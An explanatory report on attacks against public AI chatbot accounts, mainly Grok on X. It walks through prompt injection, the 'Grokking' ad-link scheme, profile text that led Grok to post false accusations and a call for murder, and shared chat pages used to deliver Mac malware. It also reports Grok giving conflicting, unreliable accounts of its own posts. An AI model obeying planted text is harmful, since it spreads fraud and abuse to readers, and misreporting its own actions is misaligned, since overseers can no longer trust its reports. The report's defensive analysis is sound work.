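# How Attackers Use Public AI Chatbot Accounts Such as Grok

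## What a public chatbot account is and why attackers want to use one

A public chatbot account is a social media account through which an AI model replies in public to any user who tags it. The best known is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which replies on X (formerly Twitter) as @grok. People tag it to ask whether a claim is true, who is in a photograph or which side of an argument is right, and the answer appears in the same thread. Attackers also tag such accounts, or get someone else to, and have used them to spread links, publish abuse, promote crypto assets, win arguments and trigger money transfers.

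### From mention to reply

Each reply starts when a user tags the account in a post, called a *mention*. Software then assembles the *context*, which is all the text and images the model will receive: standing instructions, the mention itself, the thread around it, profile data, and search results. The model writes a reply from that context, and the software posts it, often within seconds, under a name that belongs to the *operator*, the company that runs the model and its account.

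Strangers write most of the chatbot's context. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected a random sample of 169,137 mentions of Grok, with the replies, from March to May 2025. In 79.8% of cases the user was replying to a post in an existing thread. Many of the mentions had almost no content ("Is this true?", "Explain this post") and were about the post above, which somebody else had written. Other users asked Grok to identify a person in a picture, or to mock them based on their own past posts, so images and posting histories can enter the context as well. An innocent user's three-word question can therefore bring in text from whoever wrote the disputed post, from other people in the thread and from whoever wrote the material that a search turns up.

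The operator's part of the context is the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. An incident at xAI showed how much those instructions matter. On 14 May 2025 somebody altered what xAI called "the Grok response bot's prompt on X", and for several hours many people who tagged Grok about other things, such as a baseball player's salary, received replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that xAI called the change unauthorised and promised to publish its system prompts from then on. An outside attacker cannot edit the system prompt but can write in other parts of the same context.

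In a private chat, the person who writes the prompt is usually the only one who reads the chatbot's reply. In Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, said that if only the user of a tool sees its output, tricking it probably does no harm beyond an embarrassing screenshot. That was a fair description of chatbots at the time, but it fits less well now that private assistants read e-mail and web pages. Strangers can write those too, and an assistant that can send messages or spend money can do damage that no audience sees.

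Unlike a private chatbot account, a public one replies in front of people who never asked the question, and anyone can prompt it. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to October 2025. Most were short, and the most common length was three turns, but a few ran to as many as 4,000. The researchers point out that people on a social platform argue in front of an audience, which gives them motives that logs of private chats do not capture. A user may tag Grok only for the effect its answer will have on a third person.

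### The accounts, from 2022 to late 2026

Attacks on such accounts are older than Grok. In September 2022 Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs, was running a Twitter bot on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. The bot replied automatically and cheerfully to tweets about remote work. On 15 September users discovered that the bot would follow instructions they added to such tweets. It accused a US senator of being the Zodiac Killer, an unidentified murderer of the 1960s. When one user demanded a threat against the president, it replied that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". Another user got it to disclose its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work, in the "we" form.

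Ars Technica reported that hundreds of people tried the trick and that the bot shut down. The attack seems to have caused nothing worse than embarrassment. The next day, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison expressed alarm, partly about how fast the attack had spread. It needed no programming, since people could write it in plain English and adapt examples they had seen work. A public account is an unusually good source of those examples because people can see each successful attack beside its result.

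Grok began answering mentions on X on 7 March 2025, the day Bobek and colleagues' sample begins. Perplexity, an AI search firm, soon had its own account on X, @AskPerplexity. From 19 June 2025, users could tag it to get eight-second videos with sound and dialogue, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Rolls Out AI-Generated Video Clips on X, Sparking Excitement—and Concern*. It is unclear whether that account still answers in late 2026.

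Meta, by contrast, kept its assistant, Meta AI, mostly in private conversations on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In May 2026 it gave Meta AI a public account on Threads, its rival to X, as a test in Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Argentina and Singapore. Users there can tag @meta.ai under a post much as X users tag Grok. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* raised the question of whether the account would be open to the same manipulation by users that X has blamed for some of Grok's worst moments. The same announcement included a private feature, "side chats", in which a member of a group conversation can ask Meta AI about it and only that member sees the answer. In late July 2026 Meta opened private messages with the assistant to all Threads users, as Fielding (2026) reported in *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI*, while the public account remained a test in five countries. People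 in those countries could mute the account but not block it, according to The Next Web's *Meta AI arrives in Threads DMs for all users worldwide* (2026).

Grok is thus the only one of these accounts with a long public record across a whole platform, and most of the evidence about attacks concerns it. (X also has a newer product with a confusingly similar name. The "Grok bots" that Hutchinson (2026), in *X’s Grok bots get analytic search capabilities*, described in October search posts and report trends to marketers. They are not the account that people tag.)

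xAI, the company behind Grok, bought X in 2025. SpaceX then took over xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX went public in June, and on 6 July xAI became SpaceXAI, as Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reported. The older name is still more familiar and fits most of the events in question. One company now owns the platform, the model and the account, which matters for security because it can, in principle, put a check at any point in the loop. Perplexity, by contrast, could control what its model wrote but not what X let strangers post around it.

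### Why the model cannot tell an order from a quotation

The trick that brought down the Remoteli.io bot had been named only three days earlier. *Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* after seeing experiments by the data researcher Riley Goodside. Goodside told GPT-3 to translate a sentence from English to French, but the sentence contained an order to disregard the translation and write something else, and GPT-3 followed that order. It did the same after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model and that it must not follow them.

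The weakness arises because developers of these programs combine their instructions with whatever the user or the outside world supplies, and send it all to the model as one piece of text. Willison compared this to SQL injection, a well-known flaw in websites that use databases. If a site pastes what a visitor types into a database command, a visitor can type a fragment of a command that makes the database delete its records. Developers can solve that problem cleanly by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as a value whatever it contains.

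Willison hoped for something similar for language models. One OpenAI model at the time already accepted an instruction and an input in separate fields, but it still followed instructions placed in the input. By April 2023 he had concluded that separating the two was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why the comparison misleads. A database distinguishes commands from data, and the fix for SQL injection enforces that distinction. A language model has no such distinction and repeatedly predicts the next fragment from all the text so far. An instruction is text that training has made likely to precede compliance, and an attacker's sentence can have that property as easily as the operator's.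 Developers can train a model to prioritize the operator's words, mark outside text as data, or scan for suspicious phrases. These measures make attacks fail more often, but none creates a boundary that always holds, and David C thought it quite possible that nothing ever will.

Prompt injection needs a careful definition on a public chatbot account, because such an account exists to do what strangers ask. Remoteli.io wanted tweets only to supply a topic, so any order in them was an intrusion, but Grok's operator wants mentions to contain requests. Somebody who tags Grok and asks for a rude joke is using the account as its operator intended, even if the joke is unfit to publish. A mention counts as injection when it displaces the operator's own instructions. So does text that steers the reply though no one offered it as a request, such as a line buried in a post that an unsuspecting user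 has asked about. David C calls the buried kind *indirect* prompt injection, and gives the example of a job applicant who hides an order in a CV that a recruiter's software will read. *Planted text* means words or links that an attacker places where the chatbot will read them, whether the model follows them as orders or merely repeats them. In quite a few of the attacks on Grok, the account complies with a direct request from the attacker, and no injection is involved.

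### The confused deputy

An older idea in computer security covers both sorts of case. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the systems architect Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates other programs into machine code) could write debugging notes to any file the user named. It also collected statistics about its own use, and the staff let it write files in its home directory so that it could save them. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a user who had no right to touch the billing file named it as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

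A *confused deputy* is a program, like this compiler, that someone tricks into using authority they don't have themselves. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of permission, the user who ran it and the licence for its home directory, with no way to record which one it was relying on when it opened a file. His remedy was to attach a separate permission to each task, so that the compiler could write the debugging notes only where the user was allowed to write.

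A public chatbot account also acts for two parties. The user who tags it chooses the topic of the reply and often much of its content, while the operator supplies the name the reply appears under. Hardy's remedy is hard to apply here because a language model does not reliably keep track of which text came from which party. For that reason, David C calls the model an "inherently confusable" deputy and advises designers to limit what it can do when confused.

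The compiler's code in Hardy's story was correct when it was written, but became dangerous later, when somebody gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose. A chatbot's reply can become dangerous in the same way. A post that reads like a payment order is merely odd until somebody, perhaps a company with no connection to the operator, builds a program that pays out when the account posts one.

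### Who is involved and what an attacker can gain

An attack on a public chatbot account has up to four parties. The first is the attacker, an outsider with no access to the operator's servers or system prompt. Like any user, they can post, edit a profile, tag the account, open more accounts, recruit other people, or leave planted text in a thread and wait for someone to ask about it. The second is the account, which is the deputy. The third is the human audience, which includes the person who asked, other readers of the thread, and anyone who later sees the reply in a search or a screenshot. The fourth, absent from most attacks, is a *downstream bot*, a separate program that reads the account's public posts and acts on them. This model excludes an employee who rewrites the system prompt and a mistake that nobody induced, though a reader of the reply may be unable to tell either from an attack.

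The most obvious benefit to an attacker is the trust people place in the account. People can easily ignore a link or claim from an unknown profile, but are less likely to ignore the same words from a well-known account. Migliarini and colleagues argue that Grok's replies carry an implicit authority because users take them to be neutral. They infer this from users' questions, such as one asking which of three Nigerian politicians to choose based on competence and credibility. They did not ask users what they believe, so the evidence is only suggestive. Most replies reach small audiences, but a fraudster may need just one reader and can choose a thread that is already popular.

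Attackers can also use the account to get around filters. Platforms restrict what ordinary users and advertisers may post, so an attacker whose own link or insult would be blocked can try to get the chatbot to post it. The model's safety training is also a filter, but Migliarini and colleagues found that users got past Grok's without any technical skill, by having it adopt a persona or copy their tone. Any abuse the chatbot posts appears under the operator's name, so the person who asked for it may avoid a suspension.

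Some attackers want the chatbot to take their side in an argument. Platformer observed that by May 2025 X users had spent months asking Grok to settle their arguments, and a year later Engadget found a prominent "is this true" under seemingly every viral post. Anyone with a stake in such an argument has a reason to influence Grok's answer. This can be harder to detect afterwards than a planted link, because the attacker only needs the account to agree, and the reply can do that without any suspicious wording.

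If a downstream bot acts on the chatbot's posts, an attacker can use the chatbot to send that bot commands. No person has to read or believe the reply. The bot checks that the post came from the right account and carries out the command it appears to contain. If the bot can authorise transactions from a *wallet* (an account on a blockchain), the attacker can use it to move money, as happened in a theft in May 2026.

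## How many people see and believe the replies

An attack aimed at readers works only if somebody sees the chatbot's reply and takes it seriously. Researchers have measured both on X, mostly for Grok and nearly always with data from 2025. Grok's replies have much smaller audiences than one would expect from its fame.

### The audience for a typical reply

Bobek and colleagues sampled replies from Grok's first twelve weeks on X. The median reply had 44 impressions, meaning that X had displayed it 44 times, and no likes, reposts or replies. They think the person who asked is usually the main reader.

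Grok's median response time is 2.68 minutes, but the median mention of it came 5.18 hours after the thread began. Requests to verify something came even later.

A second sample, from later in the year, gives an even lower figure. For *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) collected 41,735 English-language exchanges with Grok between 15 August and 17 November 2025, and counted each reply's views, likes, replies and reposts 48 hours later. The median reply had 20 views. Three quarters had no likes, 57% had no replies and 95% had no reposts. The posts that opened those threads had a median of 39,304 views, about two thousand times as many.

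Mei and colleagues can explain part of the difference. People who tag Grok have far fewer followers than people who start the threads, and they tag it a median of 7.8 hours after the opening post, when most of the attention has probably passed. They also tag it slightly more often during quiet hours in the US. About half of the mentions were deep in a thread, where few people read.

The total audience is still large. Grok posted an average of 8,499 English-language replies an hour during that period, with a mean of 147 views each, or roughly 30 million views a day. A fault that affects every reply, such as a bad change to the system prompt, can therefore reach many people. An attacker who controls one reply and doesn't otherwise promote it should expect about twenty views.

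### Why the averages disagree

The mean of 147 views is about seven times the median of 20 because the distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a small number of replies have very large audiences. Likes are even more lopsided. Migliarini and colleagues report a mean of 38.8 likes per Grok reply in their GrokSet dataset, while Bobek and colleagues report a median of zero. Both figures could describe the same set of replies. For example, if 990 replies out of 1,000 have no likes and the other ten have 3,880 each, the median is zero and the mean is 38.8.

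The heavy tail can't fully explain the difference, because Mei and colleagues also calculated a mean, which was 0.78 likes, and GrokSet's mean is fifty times as high. Likes that arrived after the first 48 hours might explain some of the gap, but the sampling probably explains more. Mei and colleagues sampled individual exchanges, taking more from the hours when people used Grok more. Migliarini and colleagues searched for Grok's replies and then rebuilt the conversation above each one, so a long thread could contribute many posts. They acknowledge that this may favour busy or controversial threads.

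| Study | Period in 2025 | Views per Grok reply | Likes per Grok reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobek and colleagues | March to May | median 44 | median 0 |
| Mei and colleagues | August to November, English only | median 20, mean 147 | median 0, mean 0.78 |
| Migliarini and colleagues | March to October | none given | mean 38.8 |

The first two samples are better guides to an ordinary reply, while GrokSet is a better guide to busy threads, where an attacker would want to be.

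Even there, Grok's replies attract less engagement than human ones. Migliarini and colleagues left out the post that opened each thread, since opening posts get far more attention than anything below them, and compared the rest. Human replies averaged 54.5 likes to Grok's 38.8, and drew 4.48 further replies to Grok's 2.55. These averages mix dead threads with viral ones, so the researchers also fitted a model that gives each thread its own baseline and estimates how much a post gains or loses by being Grok's. Within the same thread, Grok's posts drew 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. (Strictly, the model works on the logarithm of each count plus one, so the percentages are only approximate where counts are near zero, as most are.)

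Migliarini and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of Grok's low status, saying that people use it as a utility and don't reward it as they would a person. That is plausible, but likes and replies are weak evidence about belief. Someone can read and accept an answer without liking or replying to it, and an answer that settled the question would also draw fewer replies. Grok's posts averaged slightly more quotes, which show a post to the quoting user's own followers. The averages were 0.68 for Grok's posts and 0.55 for human ones, although the margins of error overlap.

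### Whether people believe the verdicts

Many users ask Grok to judge disputes. The most common topics in GrokSet include the war in Ukraine, vaccine safety and Nigerian politics, and Migliarini and colleagues describe users calling on Grok as an authoritative arbiter in such disputes. Mei and colleagues sorted the exchanges they studied by the role Grok played. In 19.4%, users wanted Grok to support their side, and in 11.2%, Grok had to decide whether a disputed claim was true. In another 12.2%, Grok was the user's opponent, so people who consult Grok don't necessarily accept what it tells them.

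The largest study of fact-check requests, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), covers 1,671,841 English-language requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two accounts. Other estimates of the share are higher, at 17.8% of mentions in Bobek and colleagues' sample and 21.7% in Mei and colleagues'. The three figures aren't fully comparable, because both of those teams had a language model sort the mentions into categories, and Mei and colleagues allowed one exchange to count in several.

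Renault and colleagues then compared the verdicts with those of human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's account agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, which is a more realistic standard than 100%. Both accounts fell significantly short of it, though the size of the shortfall is uncertain because the sample was small.

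The versions of Grok that the researchers used through its API, the interface for programmers, did better than the public account, and their agreement with fact-checkers was not significantly below the human level. The surrounding thread, which strangers write, may make the public account's answers worse, but the API versions could also have differed in other ways, such as how much computation they used. How often the account errs on its own is a separate question from how an attacker might use the thread to get a particular verdict.

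The two accounts gave the same verdict on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. Someone who dislikes one answer therefore has a fair chance of getting a more convenient one elsewhere, and can publicise only that one.

Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States to test whether chatbot fact-checks change beliefs. Seeing the fact-checks shifted the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When the researchers revealed which model had written the fact-checks, responses to Grok's split along party lines, while responses to Perplexity's did not. Replies on X always show the account's name, so the condition that named the model is closer to what an attacker would face.

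People who asked Grok for fact-checks on X were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to request checks of posts by Republicans. Both accounts were also more likely to rate those posts inaccurate, so Republicans who consulted Grok often saw it rate their own party's posts as inaccurate.

Other experimental evidence suggests that a chatbot's political reputation affects its influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic policy misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had been led to see it as politically biased.

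It is less clear whether progressives or conservatives trust AI fact-checks more. An experiment in two countries, described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2026), found that they worked mostly on progressives. But *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) found that they could do more than traditional methods to stop Republicans from engaging with political misinformation. The two results are compatible. AI fact-checks could work less well on conservatives than on progressives and still work better than human fact-checkers, whom conservatives may trust even less.

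An attacker usually wants people to believe something false, and the clearest evidence on whether a chatbot's reply can make them do so comes from an older study. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed people news headlines along with a language model's assessments of them. The assessments did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, and when the model wrongly labelled a true headline false, people believed it less. A wrong verdict can therefore mislead people in a survey, but none of these experiments tested whether people would click on a link or send money because an account mentioned it.

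### What may have changed since 2025

Bobek and colleagues warn that their data may reflect early experimentation. In their sample, 76.8% of users tagged Grok only once. Usage could also change within days. Mei and colleagues saw a sharp rise at the end of August 2025, just after Grok's account posted a marketing video that drew more than 78 million views. They counted over 7.1 million posts tagging Grok in the last week of that month.

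In March 2026, Mantzarlis wrote in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that tens of thousands of X users a day were asking Grok to check something. Renault and colleagues' total for 2025 averages about 7,000 requests a day for Grok and Perplexity together. Demand may well have grown several times over, although the two counts may not cover the same languages or kinds of request. More requests would not necessarily mean a bigger audience for each reply, and might mean a smaller one if more replies compete for the same readers.

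How much users trust Grok is even harder to extrapolate. Mantzarlis noted that by March 2026 Grok had confidently spread false information about several breaking stories, including American strikes on Iran and the attack at Bondi Beach in Australia, and that X's head of product was correcting it in public. This may have made regular users more sceptical. But Mantzarlis, who advises against relying on Grok for breaking news, also cites research suggesting that its assessments are more often right than wrong overall and improve over time. If so, users may have good reason to trust it more than they did in 2025, which would also make an occasional planted falsehood more convincing.

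The figures for 2025 also leave out much of the audience. Mei et al. and Renault et al. studied only English text, but 48.9% of the mentions in Bobek et al.'s sample were in English. X's view counts omit anyone who saw a screenshot on another platform. Grok's numbers also cannot be used to estimate how many people read Meta AI's public replies on Threads, which has different users and ranks posts differently.

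Grok's audiences are small partly because many of its posts are replies underneath other people's posts, and that has probably not changed. But X could raise or lower the typical view count a great deal by changing where it displays those replies, and outsiders would need a new sample to notice.

### Borrowed reach

An attacker who wants a large audience therefore has to find it elsewhere. The chatbot account provides a familiar name, but how many people see it depends on what the attacker can attach that name to.

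The most obvious place to find a large audience is a thread that is already viral. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the posts that people asked Grok about averaged 957,000 impressions if they had no Community Note and 6.9 million if they had one. Community Notes are corrections written by volunteers, which X shows only when raters who usually disagree find them helpful. A few very popular posts raise these averages too, but the figures show how many views the posts near a Grok reply can get.

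A reply gets only a small part of that attention, and ordinary users lose most of it by tagging Grok hours late. An attacker who watches for popular posts and tags Grok at once can usually get its reply into the thread within minutes, directly under the opening post. Nobody has published an experiment on how much this would increase the usual twenty or forty views, but tagging Grok this way removes two of the handicaps that Mei and colleagues identified.

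Corrections are slow by comparison. Among the posts in Bobek and colleagues' sample that received a visible Community Note, the median time from publication to the note was 21 hours. In 85.7% of those cases, someone had tagged Grok before the note appeared. If Grok's verdict is wrong, it may be the only one in the thread for most of a day.

An attacker can also write the viral post, with planted text in it, and let other people tag the chatbot. Each reply has at least one attentive reader, the person who asked, so no one reply has to be popular. Some posts attract so many requests that Indicator, the publication Mantzarlis writes for, built a public dashboard to track them.

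Attackers can pay X to show a post to more people and then get the chatbot to reply beneath it. The reply adds what the attacker could not have put in the promoted post, such as a link that X would have blocked.

A screenshot can spread even if hardly anyone saw the original reply. Grok answers only about 62% of mentions, and many of its answers will be useless to the attacker, but the attacker can easily rephrase a question until one answer is suitable, then circulate a picture of that answer without the failed attempts or the leading question. Readers may have trouble checking the screenshot against the original. When Mei and colleagues returned to their sample after 48 hours, they could retrieve only 85% of Grok's replies, and for most of the missing replies they checked by hand, the user's own post was gone too.

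People with large followings can also spread a chatbot's false answers without meaning to. According to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, US politicians based widely shared posts on incorrect answers that Grok gave around the time of the "No Kings" protests against the Trump administration. There is no sign that an attacker induced those answers. But an attacker who did induce one would benefit just as much if a politician repeated it, and readers would then see the claim backed by both Grok and a politician they recognize.

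An attack through a downstream bot needs no borrowed audience, because a reply with no views at all can still set off a payment.

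## Making the account repeat planted text and links

The simplest way for an attacker to control what a chatbot posts is to plant text where the chatbot will read it, then ask a question that the text answers. The text has to go in a field that enters the model's context but that the platform's filters do not check, such as a profile or the small print under a video. The question can be one that honest users ask every day. The model uses the planted text as the answer and posts it under the operator's name.

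This works even when the model behaves as intended. Somebody who asks where a video comes from wants to know what its source label says, and a chatbot that ignored the label would be less useful. But the reply often doesn't show who wrote the text it repeats.

### The adverts on X

On 3 September 2025 Nati Tal, head of the security research group Guardio Labs, described one such scheme in a series of posts on X and named it "Grokking". The fraudsters began by paying to promote videos, using adult content as bait, and put a link in the "From:" field, a small line beneath the video player. X allows only text, images and video in promoted posts, according to The Hacker News. It would have blocked the link in the main part of the post but apparently did not check the "From:" field.

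Next, somebody replied to the advert and asked Grok where the video was from. Grok read the "From:" field and answered with the full address as a clickable link. DigitPatrox's *Threat actors abuse X's Grok AI to spread malicious links*, a repost of an article from the security news site BleepingComputer, says only that the people asking were "likely" the fraudsters themselves. Any curious viewer could have triggered the same reply, but by asking the question themselves, the fraudsters would have made sure that the link appeared, and that it appeared early.

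The links took people to disreputable ad networks through what advertisers call a smartlink, where the network pays for each visitor and decides where to send them. Guardio judged that the domains all belonged to one traffic distribution system, which is software that routes visitors among many pages. Some of those pages showed fake versions of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to check that a visitor is human. Criminals often use these fakes to persuade people to run harmful commands. Other pages delivered malware that steals information.

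Nearly everyone in this chain gained something except the person who clicked. The fraudsters got a link that X would not sell them, posted under the name of X's own chatbot, and could earn money from a visit even if the visitor installed nothing. The ad networks got traffic. xAI, whose chatbot supplied the trusted name, also received the fee for the advert because it already owned X.

Tal also thought that Grok's reply improved the link's search ranking and *domain reputation*. Search engines tend to rank a page higher when prominent sites link to it. E-mail filters and browsers judge an unfamiliar web address partly by its domain reputation, which is based on its history and what else is connected with it. A link that Grok has posted under a popular thread might therefore rank higher in searches and get past some filters elsewhere. Both effects are plausible and would outlast the advert,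 but nobody seems to have measured either.

The Hacker News reported hundreds of thousands of impressions, and BleepingComputer reported millions in some cases. These figures are for the promoted posts, and Grok's replies underneath must have had fewer views. It is hard to say how many fewer, though a reply deliberately placed under an advert probably got more than the usual twenty to forty views. There are no published counts of clicks or infections.

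There is better evidence that the scheme was organised. Guardio told The Hacker News that within a few days it had found hundreds of accounts doing this, each with hundreds or thousands of similar posts. The accounts seemed to post nonstop for several days until X suspended them, which was apparently long enough for the fraudsters to find it worthwhile to keep opening new ones.

### Whether X closed the gap

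Tal reported the scheme to X and told BleepingComputer of an unofficial confirmation that Grok's engineers had received the report. X did not answer BleepingComputer's questions before the article came out. Two days after Tal's posts, ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X’s Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, stated that fixes were "underway". But it cites only the BleepingComputer article, which mentions no fixes. Someone probably added the claim by mistake when summarising the article.

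In mid-October the security company ESET was still warning about the scheme, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025). ESET added that any platform with a built-in AI assistant could have the same problem. A warning six weeks later doesn't prove that the trick still worked, because security companies often publicise attacks after the event. X and xAI don't appear to have publicly confirmed that they fixed the "From:" field, and there appears to be no published test showing that it stayed open.

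It is also unclear what X would have had to change to fix the problem. In a post that ForkLog reproduced, Tal complained that X had no scanning for malicious links "whatsoever". If so, the "From:" field was only part of the problem. X could have closed the field within a day, and Grok could still have posted a harmful link from somewhere else. Advertisers can get around a ban on links in adverts by putting the link somewhere the ban isn't enforced. A scan of where links lead would apply equally to the advert, the field and Grok's reply.

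### A correct answer to an honest question

ESET classed the scheme as "instruction injection", another name for prompt injection. That label doesn't fit very well, because the "From:" field held a web address and no instructions. Grok answered the question correctly. A filter that searched the advert for phrases typical of prompt injection would have found none.

In SecureWorld's *Hackers Exploit Grok AI to Spread Malware Through Promoted Ads* (2025), Andrew Bolster, a research manager at the software security firm Black Duck, said the scheme was "just using the model as an amplifier for uncontrolled content". Bolster described injection in AI systems as a feature and not a bug, since a model responds to whatever is in its input. Bolster also placed Grok in the "Lethal Trifecta", a name for systems that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate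 with the outside world. The advert scheme involved no private data, so it needed only an account that reads what strangers write and posts in public.

Grok was a confused deputy here, like the compiler in Hardy's example. The advertiser did not have permission to put a link in front of that audience, but Grok did, and it posted the link for the advertiser.

### False accusations from a profile

Almost a year later, users could still make Grok post their words by writing them in their own profiles and asking Grok to repeat them. In August 2026, apparently on Tuesday the 11th, Grok repeated a claim that Elon Musk watches child sexual abuse material and a call for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) called the claim baseless and reported that people shared the posts widely.

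As far as the coverage shows, this attack contained no link and earned nobody any money. The users wanted the spectacle of Musk's own chatbot turning on its owner. The advert scheme had to get around X's rule about links, but the main obstacle here was the model's training, which should make it refuse to write a call for murder. A model may treat a request to repeat text as a request for a quotation, and chatbots have good reasons to quote unpleasant things, for example when somebody asks what a threatening post says.

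Readers on a social platform can easily mistake a quotation for the account's own claim. Because Grok's reply didn't attribute the words to a user's profile, they look like Grok's opinion, and a screenshot of the reply doesn't show the profile. The user can also change the profile a minute later, and then even someone who finds the original thread can't see where the words came from.

When users asked Grok to explain the posts, it attributed them to prompt injection and called the accusation a system error with no evidence behind it, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), a Ukrainian article relaying a report by the technology site Futurism. A few days later, IBTimes UK put this explanation in a headline, *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026).

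Grok's explanation was probably more or less right, but it adds very little to the evidence. A language model asked to explain an earlier post writes a plausible answer from a new context, without consulting a record of how it wrote that post. If other users in the thread were already talking about manipulation, Grok may have repeated their theory. The person asking can also influence the explanation by the same means that produced the original posts.

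An earlier episode shows how unreliable these explanations are. On 11 August 2025, X suspended Grok's account for about 20 minutes. Gizmodo (2025) counted three conflicting stories from Grok about the reason, and The Daily Beast noted that Grok had trouble explaining what it had posted. Anyone who asked only once would have received one confident story and had no reason to doubt it.

For the 2026 posts, the match between Grok's words and the profile text is much stronger evidence, since other users could check it while the profiles stayed unchanged. xAI's logs of what the model received would be better still, and would also show whether "glitch" is the right word. When the same person wrote the profile and the prompt, the two together were an ordinary request to post something vile, with the vile part kept out of sight in the profile, and Grok did what that person wanted.

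### Malware in shared conversations

Attackers can also exploit a chatbot company's name without using its social media account. ChatGPT, Grok and Anthropic's Claude let users publish a conversation as a web page that anyone with the link can read. The page is on the company's domain, such as chatgpt.com or grok.com, so readers who check the address find nothing wrong.

Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* traces one infection back to a page like this. On 5 December 2025, the security company investigated an alert about Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), a program that steals data from Macs. It expected a phishing e-mail or a fake installer but found neither. The victim had searched Google for how to clear disk space on a Mac. Near the top of the results were two shared conversations, one from ChatGPT and one from Grok, each with polite numbered instructions. The victim opened the ChatGPT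 page and copied a command from it into Terminal, the Mac program for running typed commands.

The command downloaded a script that asked for the system password, checked it silently and used it to take full control of the computer. The malware then collected saved passwords, browser data and the contents of crypto wallets. If it found Ledger Wallet or Trezor Suite, two popular wallet apps, it replaced the app with a fake that asked for the owner's recovery phrase, which is enough to empty the wallet. macOS gave no warning because Gatekeeper, the feature that checks downloaded apps, does not inspect commands that people paste into Terminal.

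To make the page, the attacker first steers a conversation with the chatbot until it recommends the command. Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) explains that attackers can curate the conversation before sharing it, so that readers see only the short, helpful part and not the prompting that led to it. According to IT Brew (2025), the instructions then look as though they came directly from the AI and not from an outsider. In a narrow sense they did come from the AI, just as Grok did post the fraudsters' link.

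The attacker then has to get people to the page. Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* says that attackers paid Google to promote the conversations and that the victim clicked a sponsored link. Huntress' first report attributes the high placement to manipulated search rankings, but it says in one passage that the conversations appeared above the organic (unpaid) results and in another that they surfaced organically. Attackers used both paid promotion and search manipulation around that time. Tech Edition's *Kaspersky uncovers macOS malware campaign abusing ChatGPT chat-sharing feature* (2025) reports that the security company Kaspersky found paid Google adverts leading people who searched for "chatgpt atlas", OpenAI's web browser, to a false installation guide on chatgpt.com.

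The companies already had some warning that shared conversations could appear in search results. Fortune (2025) found Grok conversations there in August 2025, including one with instructions for making an illegal drug. Google had also indexed more than 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations during a brief experiment by OpenAI. People mostly saw this as a privacy problem, since users had exposed personal details without realising it. But attackers can also use shared conversations to put their own instructions in front of people searching the web. Keeping these pages out of search results would help only partly, because an advert can link to a page that no search engine has indexed.

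Huntress' follow-up, *The AI Attack Surface*, described nine months of similar attacks, which by then also used Claude. In one, a sponsored Google result led to a shared Claude conversation disguised as an Apple Support installation guide, with instructions to paste a command into Terminal. A campaign in July 2026 hit more than 29 organisations. People who searched Bing for Claude's desktop app arrived at an *artifact*, a small web page that a user can make with Claude and publish on claude.ai. It imitated the official download page and sent visitors to another site for the malware. Anthropic does not vet artifacts, but each one carries a notice that its content is "user-generated and unverified".

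The artifact was gone by 22 July, after Huntress reported it to Anthropic, but infections through the same outside site continued into August. Huntress says such a page may last only hours or days before the provider removes it, and that this is long enough to attract many visitors. After a page is removed, the attacker can make another through a short conversation and perhaps buy another advert.

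Fraud through these shared conversations relies on the reader's trust in a familiar web address, whereas fraud through Grok's replies under adverts on X relies on trust in a familiar account. Checking the address before following instructions or typing a password is long-standing security advice, but a victim of this attack could have followed it and still been deceived. The address shows which company runs the site, but anybody with an account there may have shaped the page.

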